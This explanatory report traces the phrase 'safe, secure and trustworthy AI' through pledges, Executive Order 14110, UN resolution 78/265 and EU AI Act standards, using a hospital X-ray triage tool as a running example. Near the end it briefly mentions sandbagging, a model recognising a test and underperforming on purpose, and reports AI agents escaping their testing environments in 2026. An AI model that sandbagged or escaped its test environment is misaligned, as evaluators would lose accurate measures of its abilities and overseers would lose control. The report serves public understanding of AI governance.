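# Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: how the goal is specified, tested and enforced

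## What "safe, secure and trustworthy" means and where the phrase comes from

"Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is a policy goal that governments, AI companies and the United Nations have stated, in nearly those words, since 2023. The phrase appears in the titles of a list of company pledges, a US presidential order and a UN General Assembly resolution. It is not a technical standard, and none of those documents contains a test that a system could pass or fail. Lawmakers, standards bodies and engineers have had to develop such tests, and are still doing so.

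Safety concerns harm from a system's own behaviour or from how people use it, and security concerns harm from attackers. A system is trustworthy when there is good reason to rely on it.

Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage tool to flag the chest X-rays that a doctor should read urgently. If the tool misses a collapsed lung and the patient waits six hours, that is a safety failure. If an intruder tampers with the images or the data the tool learned from, that is a security failure, though the harm to the patient may be the same. Whether the tool is trustworthy depends on the evidence, including whether anyone has tested it on patients like this hospital's, how often it misses urgent cases, and who is accountable when it does. A tool that has never hurt anyone can still fall short of being trustworthy if nobody has checked how well it works.

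The provider is the company that develops the triage tool, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The hospital is the deployer, meaning the organisation or person that uses an AI system in its own professional work. Both terms come from the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on AI. The provider may build on another company's general-purpose model, meaning a model, such as a large language model, that people can use for many tasks and build into many systems. If the triage tool uses such a model to write a line of explanation beside each flag, the accuracy of that line depends partly on the other company, which may not have considered X-rays when developing the model.

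### From company pledges to a UN resolution

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists all eight commitments under the headings safety, security and trust.

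Under safety, the companies promised to share information about risks and to carry out "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Under security, they promised to guard their unreleased model weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine what a model does) and to reward outsiders who report weaknesses. Under trust, they promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish each model's capabilities and limits, research bias and privacy, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change. The last of these is not a property of a system, and the trust heading seems partly to collect commitments that did not fit under the other two. Safety and security also overlap, since preventing misuse comes up under both.

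Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only generative models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released, so they did not apply to any model the public was using at the time.

The wording had not settled either. The White House document uses "trustworthy" in its title but "safe, secure, and transparent" in the introduction to its list of commitments. In September, when eight more companies joined, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (White House, 2023) described the July pledges as a step towards "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note on the later UN resolution, traces the phrase to the executive order of October 2023, but the July title is three months older.

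That order was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), its text in the Federal Register, contains thirty-three definitions, but none for "safe", "secure" or "trustworthy". The closest it comes to defining them is the first of its eight guiding principles, under which AI must be safe and secure, which requires "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations". Biden left the content of those evaluations to others, and gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, 270 days to set guidelines for developing safe, secure and trustworthy systems and for red-teaming them.

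One part of the order did bind companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful models report to the government on their training runs, how they protected their model weights, and their red-team results. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The reporting rule did not require a model to achieve any particular red-team result.

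The order lasted less than fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, according to the statutory notes in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Later that month, another order, published in the Federal Register (2025), required the president's advisers to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one.

By then the UN General Assembly had taken up the phrase in resolution 78/265, its first on AI, which it adopted without a vote on 21 March 2024. The United States led the drafting, and more than 120 other member states backed the text, as Mishra reported for the UN's news service in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. Unlike Biden's order, the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), defines the phrase. It applies to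 systems in the non-military domain that are human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, responsible and oriented towards sustainable development, and that preserve privacy and fully respect human rights and international law. Systems must meet these criteria throughout their life cycle, from "pre-design" to decommissioning.

The definition doesn't mention attackers, physical harm or accidents, so "safe" and "secure" have no clear counterpart in its list. Security appears only later, in the resolution's paragraph 6.

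The resolution deliberately excludes military uses. At the time, the United States was also seeking signatures for a separate, non-binding declaration on military AI, which had the support of fifty-four countries according to the 2024 legal note. A hospital and an army can use the same model, but the resolution would cover only the hospital's use.

Paragraph 6 is where the Assembly came closest to requirements. Its seventeen items encourage states, among other things, to:

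- promote the testing of systems, and the reduction of their risks, before anyone deploys them;
- give users and outsiders a way to report vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents afterwards;
- invest in safeguards, including physical security and the security of AI systems;
- promote watermarks, labels and other records of where content came from, "where technically feasible and appropriate";
- promote transparency and human oversight where systems make or support decisions about people, for example through notice, explanation, human review and redress.

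Other items deal with copyright, bias, the gender digital divide, minority languages and jobs. Throughout, the Assembly "encourages" states to act where appropriate and in line with national priorities. Its language is firmer in paragraph 5, where it calls on states to stop using systems that are impossible to operate in compliance with human rights law.

The resolution gives no test for any of the properties it lists. A hospital that wanted to know whether its triage tool was "reliable" in the resolution's sense would find no error rate, no method for measuring one, and no body to ask. This is not quite a drafting failure, because a text that 193 countries can accept without a vote was unlikely to contain numbers, and General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, as Grabowska (2025) points out in calling the text an appeal or manifesto. Without a shared test, however, two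 governments can both endorse the resolution while holding the same tool to quite different standards.

### Three lists of what trustworthy AI requires

More detailed lists already existed. In 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI, appointed by the European Commission, published seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023 lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI in 2019 and revised them in May 2024.

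| | EU expert group (2019) | NIST framework (2023) | OECD principles (revised 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole list | Human agency and oversight; technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity, non-discrimination and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; accountability | Valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; fair, with harmful bias managed | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; accountability |
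| Transparency | A requirement of its own | Shares an entry with accountability | A principle, together with explainability |
| Accuracy | Within technical robustness and safety | Within valid and reliable | Not named; systems should "function appropriately" |
| Information integrity | Not named; effects on democracy come under societal well-being | Not in the list; NIST added it in a 2024 companion on generative AI | Named under robustness, security and safety since 2024 |
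| Cybersecurity | Within technical robustness and safety, as resilience to attack | Secure and resilient | Within robustness, security and safety |
| Accountability | A requirement of its own, including audit and redress | Shares an entry with transparency | A principle of its own |

The lists overlap a good deal and differ mostly in how they group the same qualities, but two differences matter more. The first is information integrity, meaning the accuracy, traceability and reliability of the information people receive. It was added to the OECD's principles and NIST's guidance only in 2024, after image and text generators had come into wide use. NIST covers it in a companion to its framework, which Biden had ordered in Executive Order 14110. The second is human oversight, which comes first in the European list but has no entry of its own in NIST's, although NIST discusses it elsewhere in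 the framework.

There is also disagreement about whether "trustworthy" includes safety and security. NIST uses it as the overall term, with safety and security as two of its parts, so "safe, secure and trustworthy" lists the whole alongside two of its parts. The July 2023 commitments made trust a third heading, separate from safety and security, with its own contents. NIST's usage fits better with trustworthiness as good grounds for reliance, since nobody has good grounds for relying on a tool that is dangerous or easy to break into.

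NIST acknowledges that the properties grouped under "trustworthy" can conflict. For example, the most accurate version of the triage tool may also be the one whose flags are hardest to explain. None of the three lists contains a rule for choosing between accuracy and explainability.

### Being trusted and being trustworthy

Trust is an attitude towards a person or thing, while trustworthiness is a quality of that person or thing, and either can exist without the other. Doctors may trust a triage tool because its screen looks professional and it has been right all week, even though it misses one collapsed lung in five. They may also ignore a very good tool because the last one was bad. A provider can raise trust through advertising without changing its system, so "earn the people's trust", the wording of the July 2023 document, is a weaker aim than it sounds. The philosopher Onora O'Neill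 has long argued, about institutions in general, that more trust is not a sensible aim, because people benefit from placing trust in those who deserve it and withholding it from those who do not.

Some philosophers object that the word "trustworthy" does not apply to machines. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguished trust from mere reliance, because people can feel betrayed when a friend they trusted fails them but only disappointed when an alarm clock does. Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) applied a similar distinction to AI and concluded that people can rely on AI systems but not, properly speaking, trust them, because the systems have no goodwill towards anyone and cannot bear responsibility for what they do. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense and a marketing story in 2019, arguing that only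 people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. The objection also matters in practice, because people who place their trust in the machine can overlook the company behind it.

We can accept the objection to the word "trustworthy" and still ask whether relying on the triage tool is justified. Relying on a bridge or a drug is justified when evidence supports it, such as load calculations, inspection records or clinical trials. Likewise, calling the triage tool trustworthy can mean that the evidence supports relying on it for a stated use and within stated limits. Excellent results on adults, for example, would not justify relying on it in a children's ward.

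This seems right, but it only partly answers the objection. Part of the evidence for relying on a drug is that its maker can be sued and its regulator can withdraw it. Hospitals cannot repeat the provider's tests themselves, so they depend on people who had reasons to be honest and careful. Trust in the full sense is therefore still needed in providers, deployers and regulators. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar argument in July 2026. In *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*, he said that aviation, medicine and nuclear energy became trusted technologies because "we acted to hold their makers to account".

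### The goal in late 2026

Guterres was opening the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum in which every member state has a seat. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) had set the terms for the forum and for a scientific panel of forty experts. "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" is still the title of a discussion theme there. The programme published by the United Nations groups it with making national approaches compatible, and puts transparency, accountability and human oversight under human rights.

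The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as the gap between countries in access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. Guterres had asked more specifically for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027.

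Guterres went further on 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). These are roughly what resolution 78/265 lacks. The reports differ on timing. In allAfrica's account he asked states to "begin discussions"; in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) he urged them to develop the framework within a year. He leaves office at the end of December, so holding states to that date will fall to his successor.

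## How a principle becomes a requirement that can be checked

To turn a principle such as "AI should be accurate and overseen" into a test, somebody has to decide how to count a system's errors, how many are too many, on which patients, and who does the counting. In the European Union those decisions fall into a chain of six steps. For the accuracy of the triage tool, they look like this:

1. Principle: AI should be accurate.
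2. Legal duty: under Article 15 of the AI Act, the tool must have "an appropriate level of accuracy".
3. Technical standard: a published document sets out how to measure the accuracy of systems that read images.
4. Test with an acceptance criterion: the tool must flag at least 90% of the X-rays in a test set that show an urgent finding.
5. Evidence file: the provider records which images it used, how it ran the test and what came out.
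6. Conformity assessment: the provider or an outside body checks the tool and the file against the law before the tool goes on sale.

The first number appears in the fourth step, and this is deliberate. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have put only "essential requirements" into many product laws and left the technical detail to standards. The European Commission explained this in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

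### From the AI Act to a standard

The AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, such as social scoring, and below them a group of high-risk uses. The Act applies its full set of requirements to high-risk systems, which are classified by where people use them or the product they belong to. Annex III lists the uses, which include sorting job applications, scoring exams, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover lifts, toys, medical devices and other products. Most other AI systems face few or no requirements under the Act.

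The triage tool most likely falls under Annex I, since EU law treats diagnostic software as a medical device. Its provider must manage risks, govern the data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform the hospital, make human oversight possible, and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, cybersecurity and robustness, which is the ability to keep performing when inputs or conditions differ from those expected. The provider must also run a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing, monitoring and correcting its products.

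In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for these duties. Both are private bodies whose members are the national standards institutes. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, has existed since June 2021. The request covers ten areas: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

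*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) describes how the committee works. Experts draft the text under national delegations and choose their verbs carefully, because "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. An annex then maps the standard's clauses to provisions of the law. For example, a clause on counting missed findings would be mapped to Article 15. After public comment and a vote by the national bodies, the standard goes to the Commission. Bisconti and Galisai consider the annex critical because a vague mapping gives providers less legal protection and leaves more room for dispute in court.

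A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request to show how a legal requirement can be met. The Commission then decides whether to give it legal force by citing it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means the law treats it as meeting the requirement the standard covers unless an authority proves otherwise. A provider may show compliance in another way, but it must then defend its own method.

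Outside consultants usually check standards before the Commission cites them, but for the AI Act the Commission decided to use its own staff, working from the consultants' checklist. A standard passes only if its tests are reproducible, an outsider can verify the results objectively, and the wording leaves no room for arbitrary choices. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the drafts and found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together. If the Commission still cites a poor standard, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

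### Why AI strains the chain

Engineers test a steel bolt by pulling it until it breaks, and a second laboratory measures nearly the same breaking force. Bisconti and Galisai give several reasons why AI systems are harder to test this way.

The same model can produce different outputs from the same input. If the triage tool writes a line of explanation beside each flag, that line may change each time a doctor opens the same X-ray. In its laboratory, the provider can remove most of this variation by fixing the random seeds (the starting values for the model's random choices), software versions and hardware, but the hospital will run the tool under other conditions.

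A system's behaviour also depends on data, which providers often obtain from others with incomplete documentation. A standard that ignored the data would miss a main source of failure, but requiring full control over every training image would keep many legitimate products off the market.

Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, are a further weakness. A model can score well by picking up surface patterns, and a small change in the images can then cause a large drop in performance. For example, the triage tool might have learned that X-rays from portable machines tend to come from very sick patients. It would do well in hospitals that use portable machines mainly for very sick patients, and badly elsewhere.

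Finally, models and the conditions they are used in change after release. Providers update the models, and hospitals buy new scanners and admit different patients. A test at launch is weak evidence of how well the tool works two years later, but repeating the full test after every small update could cost more than most providers can afford.

Bisconti and Galisai propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties under controlled variation, rather than as identical outputs. The provider would fix seeds and versions and measure a baseline. It would then vary the conditions, for instance by adding noise to the images or switching hardware, and report how much each result changes. It would also give the outside laboratory a packaged copy of the test environment so that the laboratory could rerun the test. The laboratory would need to find the same miss rate, within a stated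 margin, even if some individual X-rays were flagged differently.

This seems the right definition for a system whose outputs vary, though the paper is a proposal and reports no trial in which separate laboratories reached matching results. Somebody still has to decide what error rate is acceptable, because a tool that misses one collapsed lung in five on every run and every machine is perfectly stable.

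A general standard cannot set thresholds for every use, because a miss rate that is tolerable in moderating online comments would be unacceptable in diagnosis. Bisconti and Galisai therefore propose that general ("horizontal") standards define families of tests and the form of the evidence for all AI systems, while sector profiles set thresholds for a particular kind of use. In their example, a profile for clinical triage would take its tests from the general standard on robustness and add a minimum sensitivity (the share of urgent cases that the tool flags) and a minimum specificity (the share of non-urgent cases that it leaves alone). It would also require the tool's stated confidence to match how often it is right (calibration) across groups of patients. A profile for railways could reuse the same tests with quite different thresholds.

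The split is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision to a profile for clinical use, which JTC 21 does not appear to be writing. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists the committee's major drafts as of July 2026. The list includes evaluation methods for computer vision, which would be relevant to the triage tool, but no clinical profile.

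### Five draft clauses for the triage tool

The table shows what such a profile might contain, with "it should be accurate and overseen" turned into five clauses. Each clause has a measure, a threshold, a condition and a party that must meet it. The numbers are invented, and a real profile would need clinical evidence for each one.

| Clause | Measure | Threshold | Condition | Responsible party |
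|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Missed cases | Share of X-rays with a listed urgent finding that the tool flags | At least 90%, at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval | Adult X-rays from three hospitals that supplied no training images, with women and men counted separately | Provider |
| 2. False alarms | Share of X-rays without such a finding that the tool leaves unflagged | At least 85%, at the lower end of the 95% confidence interval | The same X-rays | Provider |
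| 3. Stability | Fall in the share of urgent X-rays flagged, compared with the baseline test | No more than 2 percentage points | Repeat runs, every scanner model named in the instructions, and every update before release | Provider |
| 4. Unflagged X-rays | Share of unflagged X-rays that a doctor reads within 24 hours | At least 99% | Every day on which the tool is in use, weekends included | Hospital |
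| 5. Correction of errors | Share of the tool's errors that doctors notice and correct | At least 80% | A test twice a year, using past X-rays on which the tool is known to have been wrong | Hospital |

The confidence interval in clauses 1 and 2 is the range in which the true figure plausibly lies, given the size of the test. Using the lower end of that range stops a provider from passing because of a chance good result on only forty images. Clause 2 is needed because a tool that flagged every X-ray would pass clause 1 but be useless.

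The oversight half of the principle is harder to put into a product standard than the accuracy half, because clauses 4 and 5 bind the hospital. Under the Commission's checklist, the requirements in a harmonised standard should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of an organisation. A standard could oblige the provider to build in an override button and explain when to use it, but it probably could not oblige a hospital to have enough doctors on duty at the weekend. The staffing requirement would have to go into the provider's instructions for use, which the AI Act obliges deployers to follow, and into the hospital's own procedures.

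Once the clauses are settled, the provider can assemble its file. Bisconti and Galisai would organise it around an assurance case, a structured argument that links each claim about the system to its evidence and states the remaining risk. For clause 1, the claim is the 90% figure, and the evidence is the test report, the origin of the images and the variation between runs. The remaining risk comes from anything the test did not cover, such as children. The provider would update the argument whenever it retrained the model or the conditions of use changed.

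Who then checks the file depends on the kind of system. For most uses in Annex III, the provider does the check itself. If a medical device already needs an outside check, a notified body, which is a private or public organisation that a member state has authorised to do such checks, also checks the device against the AI requirements in the same procedure.

### One standard in force and the rest in draft

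Little of this process is operating yet. CEN and CENELEC missed the April 2025 deadline for delivering the standards. The Commission revised its request in June and extended the deadline to August 2025, which they also missed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The Parliament's research service last updated that timeline in October 2026.

The delay led lawmakers to amend the Act itself through the Digital Omnibus on AI, published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Its recitals list late standards as one reason why compliance had become more burdensome than expected. The European Parliament (2026) voted for the final text on 16 June 2026. The regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. It entered into force on 27 July, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records. The Parliament's timeline gives 29 May as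 the adoption date, which cannot be right because Parliament had not yet voted.

The main dates are now these:

- The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025.
- Most other rules have applied since 2 August 2026.
- A new ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.
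- Duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned.
- Duties for high-risk AI in Annex I products, which would include the triage tool, start on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would have tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, so the duties will start whether or not the standards exist. Lawmakers also made it less certain which requirements will apply to the triage tool, because the Commission can now limit particular AI Act requirements for products whose own safety law gives equal protection, which could include medical devices.

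One standard, EN 18286, has completed the whole process. It sets out the quality management system that providers need under Article 17 of the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited it in a decision that took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A provider that follows the standard is now presumed to comply with the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers.

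That has some value, but not much for the hospital. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as specific to no sector and as one part of a larger set. It governs how a company runs its work. A company can follow it fully and still sell a tool that misses too many collapsed lungs, because the standards that would show how to measure the misses are not finished. Portail Qualité listed the drafts still open in July 2026, which covered risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, computer vision, cybersecurity, bias, datasets and conformity assessment. In October the Parliament's researchers reported that every standard except EN 18286 was still under development.

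The remaining time is short. EN 18286 went out as a public draft on 30 October 2025, according to CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, and the Commission cited it almost a year later. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to release a draft for comment by mid-December 2026 for the Commission to cite the finished standard by 2 December 2027. Providers would then have no time to apply it before their duties began.

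This process has hardly started for general-purpose models. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for them. It points providers to a voluntary code of practice, but following it gives them no presumption of conformity. If the triage tool relies on such a model to write its explanations, the tool's provider will have to examine that part of the system without a harmonised standard for the model.

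### The voluntary route

Any organisation can use NIST's risk management framework free of charge, without waiting for the EU. The framework lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI and groups the work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage). Each organisation chooses its own measures and decides how much risk to accept, so two providers with miss rates of 5% and 20% could both follow the framework faithfully.

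ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard of December 2023, goes a step further, because an outside auditor can certify that a company meets it. It describes a management system for AI, much as the older ISO 9001 does for quality in general. The Commission considered whether it could serve for Article 17 and concluded that it could not. One reason was a different understanding of risk. In ISO's management standards, risk is the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. In the AI Act, it combines the probability of harm with the severity of that harm, so a missed collapsed lung counts whether or not it costs the provider anything. (ISO/IEC 42001 does also require companies to assess effects on people.)

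Article 17 requires companies to report serious incidents to authorities and communicate with notified bodies, but neither ISO standard covers these requirements, according to a comparison by the British standards body BSI (2026). ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company choose which controls to apply, including those on data.

A company could obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate years before the Commission cited EN 18286. A hospital that bought a triage tool in 2025 could at least ask for that certificate, though it would not show the tool's miss rate.

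### Who sets the threshold

Clause 1 would let the tool miss up to one urgent X-ray in ten. That limit reflects a judgement about how long some patients may wait so that doctors have fewer false alarms to deal with, and engineers have no special authority to make that judgement. Similar judgements arise over bias in recruitment software or errors in face recognition, where people's rights are at stake. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised this in September 2025 in the letter that opened her inquiry into the AI standards, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She wrote that the standards bodies have to make discretionary choices that go beyond technical matters.

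The inquiry followed a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying. The group objected that large companies dominated JTC 21 and that the public could not see the minutes of its meetings or find out whom its experts worked for. The Commission replied that it had no record of the experts' employers. Under the CEN-CENELEC code of conduct, participants who use information from outside the official minutes may not reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent. The Commission also argued that releasing the working papers would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell the finished standards.

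The evidence on who takes part is contradictory. The European Commission conceded in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (January 2025) that industry made up the majority of participants. A year later, it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half. The membership may have changed, or the categories may differ, since an independent expert can also be a consultant with corporate clients. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because there is no public list of affiliations.

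The law on secrecy is only partly settled. The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law since a 2016 case over building materials, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing finished standards. It did not rule on disclosing minutes or lists of participants, as European Ombudsman Anjinho noted in April 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). Her decision of 25 November found no maladministration by the Commission (European Ombudsman, 2026), but two days later her office announced that she had asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

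The Commission has a fair argument for involving industry, because writing a usable test takes people who have built and tested such systems. But that does not explain why the public may not know which companies these experts come from. Other interests are also represented. A small-business association chairs the working group that wrote EN 18286, and trade unions lead the group on inclusiveness. The consumer association ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the start and expects it to bring stronger safeguards against unsafe or misleading AI, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Anyone may comment on a draft during the public enquiry. Taking part in years of meetings is expensive, however, and the Commission acknowledges that cost and a lack of specialist skills still hold such groups back, despite EU grants.

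Delay is currently the more serious complaint. Without a standard, providers are still bound by a duty to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", but each provider chooses its own measure, test images and threshold, and each assessor has to judge a different kind of proof. This is Bisconti and Galisai's main argument for having standards, and it seems a strong one. A small company would find it hard to defend its own method to a regulator, and a hospital could not compare two tools whose makers had counted errors differently.

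As a fallback, Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission write its own "common specifications", which also bring a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so, though it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

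## Safety: hazards, acceptable risk and the decision to release

A limit such as one missed X-ray in ten usually comes from risk management, which engineers also use for drugs, lifts and aircraft. They call a product safe when the remaining risk is acceptable. The draft European standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), is based on the same idea. CEN and CENELEC released it to their members for comment in May 2026. It defines risk as the AI Act does, as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

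### Article 9 applied to the triage tool

Lawmakers made a rough assessment of risk when they decided which uses of AI count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act's criteria are often abstract, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out, so lawmakers left part of the concrete assessment to providers and deployers. Article 9 sets out the provider's share of that work (European Commission, *Article 9*, as amended in July 2026).

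Suppose a hospital takes 20,000 adult chest X-rays a year and 400 of them show an urgent finding. With these and other invented numbers, the provider's work on one hazard would look like this:

1. Identify the hazard. A hazard is a potential source of harm, here the tool's failure to flag a collapsed lung. The provider considers the intended purpose and also "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a night shift using the tool on children when the instructions limit it to adults.
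2. Estimate the risk. If the tool flags 90% of urgent X-rays, it misses 40 a year. If one in ten of those patients suffers a serious injury because of the wait, that makes four injuries a year.
3. Control the risk. Article 9 puts changes to the design first, then protective measures against whatever design cannot remove, then information and training for the hospital. Retraining halves the misses to 20. The software also moves any X-ray that nobody has read within four hours to the top of the list, and now only one missed patient in twenty suffers an injury.
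4. Judge what remains. This hazard still causes one injury a year, which is the residual risk. The provider must find that acceptable, and must then reach the same finding for all the hazards together.
5. Repeat after release. The provider collects data from hospitals and goes through the steps again, for instance when a new scanner model raises the number of misses.

The overall judgement in step 4 is needed because controls affect one another. Retraining the tool to catch more collapsed lungs may produce more false alarms, and doctors who see too many may start to ignore the flags.

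Providers must also test the system before release, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they define before testing. Otherwise, a provider could see the results and set the thresholds at whatever the system had achieved.

Whether one injury a year is acceptable depends on the baseline. Without the tool, all 400 urgent patients would wait in the ordinary queue, and at a rate of one in ten, 40 of them would come to harm. The tool looks excellent by that comparison, but worse than a hospital with enough radiologists to read every image within the hour. Article 9 doesn't specify a baseline. It requires only that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", and doesn't say who should judge it.

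In practice, the provider judges whether a risk is acceptable. The draft standard requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptability but sets no acceptable levels. It defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", which leaves a medical software company, for example, to find out what those values are and turn them into a number. An annex covers the evidence for such criteria, and a note describes consultation as useful when setting them. A standard for every kind of AI system may not be able to be more specific, for the reasons that led Bisconti and Galisai to propose separate profiles for each sector.

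*Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links acceptable residual risk to a principle from safety regulation, that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In British safety law, this means that a company has to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a cheap software change would prevent the last remaining injury, the provider would have to make it, even if the tool already compared well with the system it replaced. This is a better test than a fixed limit because it gives the provider a reason to keep reducing risk after reaching the limit, but someone still has to decide how much money preventing an injury is worth.

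The method fits rights less well than injuries. The draft counts interference with a fundamental right as harm, even if the person suffers no loss and never learns of it. It also recognises absolute rights, which nobody may limit, even in an emergency. No rate of violating those rights is acceptable, so multiplying probability by severity doesn't help. The draft has a separate annex on criteria for rights.

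Providers should have the finished text before they need it, but not long before. According to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, the German public enquiry on the draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026. Publication is planned for 30 March 2027, eight months before the duties for Annex III systems begin, and the Commission would still have to cite the standard in that time.

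### Where the method breaks down

Unlike general-purpose models, the triage tool has one purpose, a known group of users and a harm that hospitals can count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines each stage of the standard process for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. It finds that most AI risk standards predate such models or address narrower systems.

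The first difficulty is listing the hazards. The same model can write software, translate a contract and answer questions about chemistry, and what it can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. A provider can't work out how each use could be misused if it doesn't know what people will use the model for. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and report that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

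Likelihood is even harder to estimate. The figure of four injuries a year came from counting X-rays and patients, but nobody has a comparable count of epidemics that began with advice from a chatbot. In *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) note, for example, that we may know a model can help with certain hacking tasks without being able to estimate how many more cyberattacks will follow or how much worse they will be. Specialists also still disagree about what the risks are, as Rough (2026) notes in *AI safety*, her briefing for the House of Commons Library.

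It is much easier to show that a model can do something than to show that it can't. A single success proves that the model has the capability. But if testers ask a model 300 times for a workable recipe for a dangerous pathogen and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred, at the usual 95% confidence level, and a popular model receives far more than 300 requests. Even this bound holds only if the testers' attempts resemble those of a determined attacker, who might succeed with a better prompt or an added search tool. The model might also have recognised the test and underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

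Régis and her co-authors point out that an AI system's behaviour in a test does not always predict its behaviour in use. The tests can also be hazardous. In 2026, AI agents from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI escaped their testing environments.

### Capability thresholds in place of likelihoods

Frontier developers decide in advance which safeguards each level of capability calls for, then assess what a model can do. They have largely stopped trying to estimate how often a catastrophe would happen.

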